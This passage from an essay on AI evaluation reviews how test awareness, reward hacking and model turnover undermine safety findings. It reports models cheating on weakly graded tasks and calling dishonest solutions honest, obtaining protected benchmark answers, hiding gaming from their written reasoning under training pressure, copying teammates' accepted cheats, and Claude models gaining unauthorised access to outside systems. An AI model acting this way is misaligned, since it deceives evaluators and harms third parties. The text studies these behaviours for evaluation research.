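Recognition also weakens the rule of three. If a model never fails on tests it recognises, only the other trials provide evidence, and the upper limit after n trials without a failure becomes

3/[n(1 − r)]

For 3,000 trials, the limit is 0.1% if the model recognises none of the tests, 0.22% if it recognises 54% and 1% if it recognises 90%. If it recognises all of them, the test sets no limit. The level of awareness estimated for Opus 4.6 therefore weakens the limit moderately, but Anthropic has released several newer models since.

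### Better behaviour, worse behaviour or no change

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a different result for a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. On a task that tempts models to cheat, adding one sentence that identified the task as part of a benchmark cut the share of runs with cheating from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task, and peralice calls it tentative.

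Models can also behave worse when they recognise a test. *models may behave worse when eval aware* reports that Gemini sometimes took more undesired actions after reasoning that a scenario was artificial, typically because it treated the scenario as a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. This can be dangerous if the scenario is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

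The difference p − q can therefore be positive, negative or zero, so evaluators cannot simply add a safety margin to every score. The difference also causes disputes about what an improvement means. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 in tests because they were better trained or because they recognised the tests. In another case, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument*, an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model seemed to know it was being tested.

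More realistic tests should lower r. Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026) reports that Anthropic has built a set of simulations called Siren for this purpose. But evaluators still need to measure how many tests a model recognises. At the UK institute, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested both whether four models would sabotage safety research and whether the models could tell the scenarios from real use.

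### Gaming the grading

A model can also exploit the way a test is graded. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and obtained its protected answers. This affects the score in the same way as contamination, but the model got the answers during the test, through its own actions.

Training can hide this behaviour from evaluators. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a run in which training also acted directly on the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before it answers. The run was small and not part of any released model. During training, signs of gaming in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about gaming in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of gamed solutions that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2%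 to 36.4%.

Suppose the model gamed 100 solutions at the start of the run and mentioned the gaming in its reasoning for 89 of them. After a 26% increase, it would game 126 solutions in the same number of attempts and mention the gaming in 80. An evaluator who counted only the mentions would report a 10% improvement, although gaming had increased by about a quarter. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of gaming stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the drop in mentions. Tumour volume remained a good proxy for survival at one hospital after another, whereas here training weakened the link between mentions of gaming and gaming itself.

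Low rates of cheating therefore need checking too. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. peralice also found a large improvement on a benchmark of tasks that tempt models to cheat, where Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and the next best model in about 30%. Some of the cheating at first looked like grader mistakes, because Fable 5.2 had described its solutions as honest when the code did something materially different. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with weak grading, and peralice tentatively thinks it exploits weak graders about as much as the next best model does.

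### Cheating that spreads between agents

Anna's tumour does not change because of what Ben's tumour does, but agents that share their work can influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, a third cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work. The other results compare agents that had seen different things:

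| Situation | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat | 34% |
| On a new task, after earlier seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
| On a new task, after earlier seeing an empty record | 32% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with a cheating neighbour | 44% |
| In the same networks, without one | 2% |

Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) adds that just 4% cheated when their teammates' record contained only legitimate work. It reports that the first cheat was planted in most of the experiments, and that models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

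Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Anthropic's Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied the cheat, so by the rule of three the copying rate could still be as high as 1.5%. This limits Vaid's finding but does not refute it, because Mawer tested only one product and put the cheat in the project's code, whereas Vaid's agents saw a record of what teammates had submitted.

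Tests of isolated agents can miss this effect. If 4% of agents cheat after seeing only honest work, 94% cheat after seeing an accepted cheat, and one team in ten has such a cheat in its record, the overall cheating rate is 0.1 × 94% + 0.9 × 4% = 13%. Agents in the same team are also not independent trials. If any two teammates' results have a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 agents in teams of ten provide only as much information as 1,000/(1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 182 independent agents.

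### Findings about models that developers have replaced

Even an accurate measurement of a model may soon be out of date. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and counted the finding as expired if the trend put the effect in September 2026 at a fifth or less of its published size. For example, Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake. By this rule, their finding would expire once the rate fell to 11%.

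| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, inventing citations, abandoning correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Social biases, judges' preference for longer answers, vulnerability to hidden instructions |
| Persisting | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Judges' preference for their own output, praise that follows the user's preference |

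Most of the findings had expired or weakened within 15 months of publication. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, notes that the study itself would probably have gone stale during months of peer review. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) cites a study on AI therapy that tested older models: GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku. Some findings last only days. peralice wrote that models often keep cheating even when it is obvious that they are being tested, and four days later Fable 5.2 was a counterexample.

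A finding that no longer holds for newer models may have been true when it was published. GPT-3.5 may have invented 55% of its citations, and the only sure way to check is to repeat the test on GPT-3.5. A steady decline in the effect from older to newer models suggests that it was real, because a false finding should not appear in the older models either.

The winner's curse makes weakened findings harder to interpret. In the earlier example, a true AUC of 0.60 appeared as 0.65 in the significant studies, so the true effect, measured from 0.5, was two-thirds of the published one. A rerun would make the effect seem a third weaker, although the effect had not changed. Widely cited findings may be especially prone to this, since striking results attract citations. They are also not a random sample, so the percentages may not apply to AI research in general.

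Most failures in radiomics look like false or misinterpreted findings. Lung cancer did not change between the publication of the Aerts signature and the discovery that the signature mainly tracked tumour volume. Some radiomics findings may become outdated, because a new drug can change who survives and a new scanner can change the features. Still, a failed replication in radiomics usually counts against the original claim, whereas in AI it may only mean that the model has changed. A false finding can therefore be defended by blaming a change in the model, and nobody can check that explanation once the developer has withdrawn the old model.

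Reassuring findings can expire too, as METR's verdict on Anthropic's July models may do once a more capable model replaces them.

### Capability claims that outsiders can check

Tests are also easy to repeat on new AI models. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, scored Google's new model on the day it was announced, at a cost of $1.99 per task (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). A day later, *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) reported complaints that the model did worse in real use than its benchmark scores suggested. Google defended the scores. Only selected users had access at first, but more people can try the model on their own work as access widens. Mawer's one-person test appeared 11 days after Vaid's paper. By contrast, a radiomics team checking a signature for two-year recurrence might need years to find new patients and wait for their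 outcomes.

Researchers can also use reruns to correct the test. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Yue and Vance ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions and found 63 wrong answer keys. These errors would have cut 1.2 points from the score of a model that answered every question correctly, almost as much as the 1.4-point range that Messing found between prompt wordings.

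Many capabilities can be shown without a benchmark. If a model writes a program that works, or a proof that a proof checker accepts, the result is valid even if the model detected that it was being tested. It may still be unclear whether the model worked out the solution or reproduced it from its training data, and whether it could do the same again. But customers who rely on an exaggerated claim about programming ability will be disappointed within days.

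A wrong radiomic prediction is much harder to notice. If Anna's predicted risk of recurrence is 43% but her true risk is 30%, her doctor cannot tell from her outcome alone. The doctor would need to follow about 50 patients with the same predicted risk for two years to get a 95% margin of error as small as the 13-point difference.

### Ruling out a rare harm

A single transcript of a model breaking into a computer system proves that it can do so, but no number of harmless transcripts can prove that it never will. It is as hard to show that a model cannot help an attacker as to show that it never causes a rare harm, because a poor prompt or deliberate underperformance could hide the ability. Rerunning tests helps establish such claims only if the new runs could reveal what the old ones missed.

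In the search that followed the four security incidents, Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, or about one per 47,000 transcripts. If each incident occupied a single transcript, a test with 500 such runs would have had a 1% chance of containing one.

The scan had also missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access, which Anthropic discovered in August while preparing material for METR. These contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, filtered them for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

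This is far more evidence than a benchmark of a few hundred prompts provides, but its value depends on how well Claude recognises harmful behaviour by other Claude models. If the review catches only half of such incidents, the upper limit on their true rate doubles. Queen and Zou found that newer models favour their own output more strongly than older models do when acting as judges. That preference may not affect a search for security incidents, but having another company's model review a sample of the flagged transcripts would be an inexpensive way to check.
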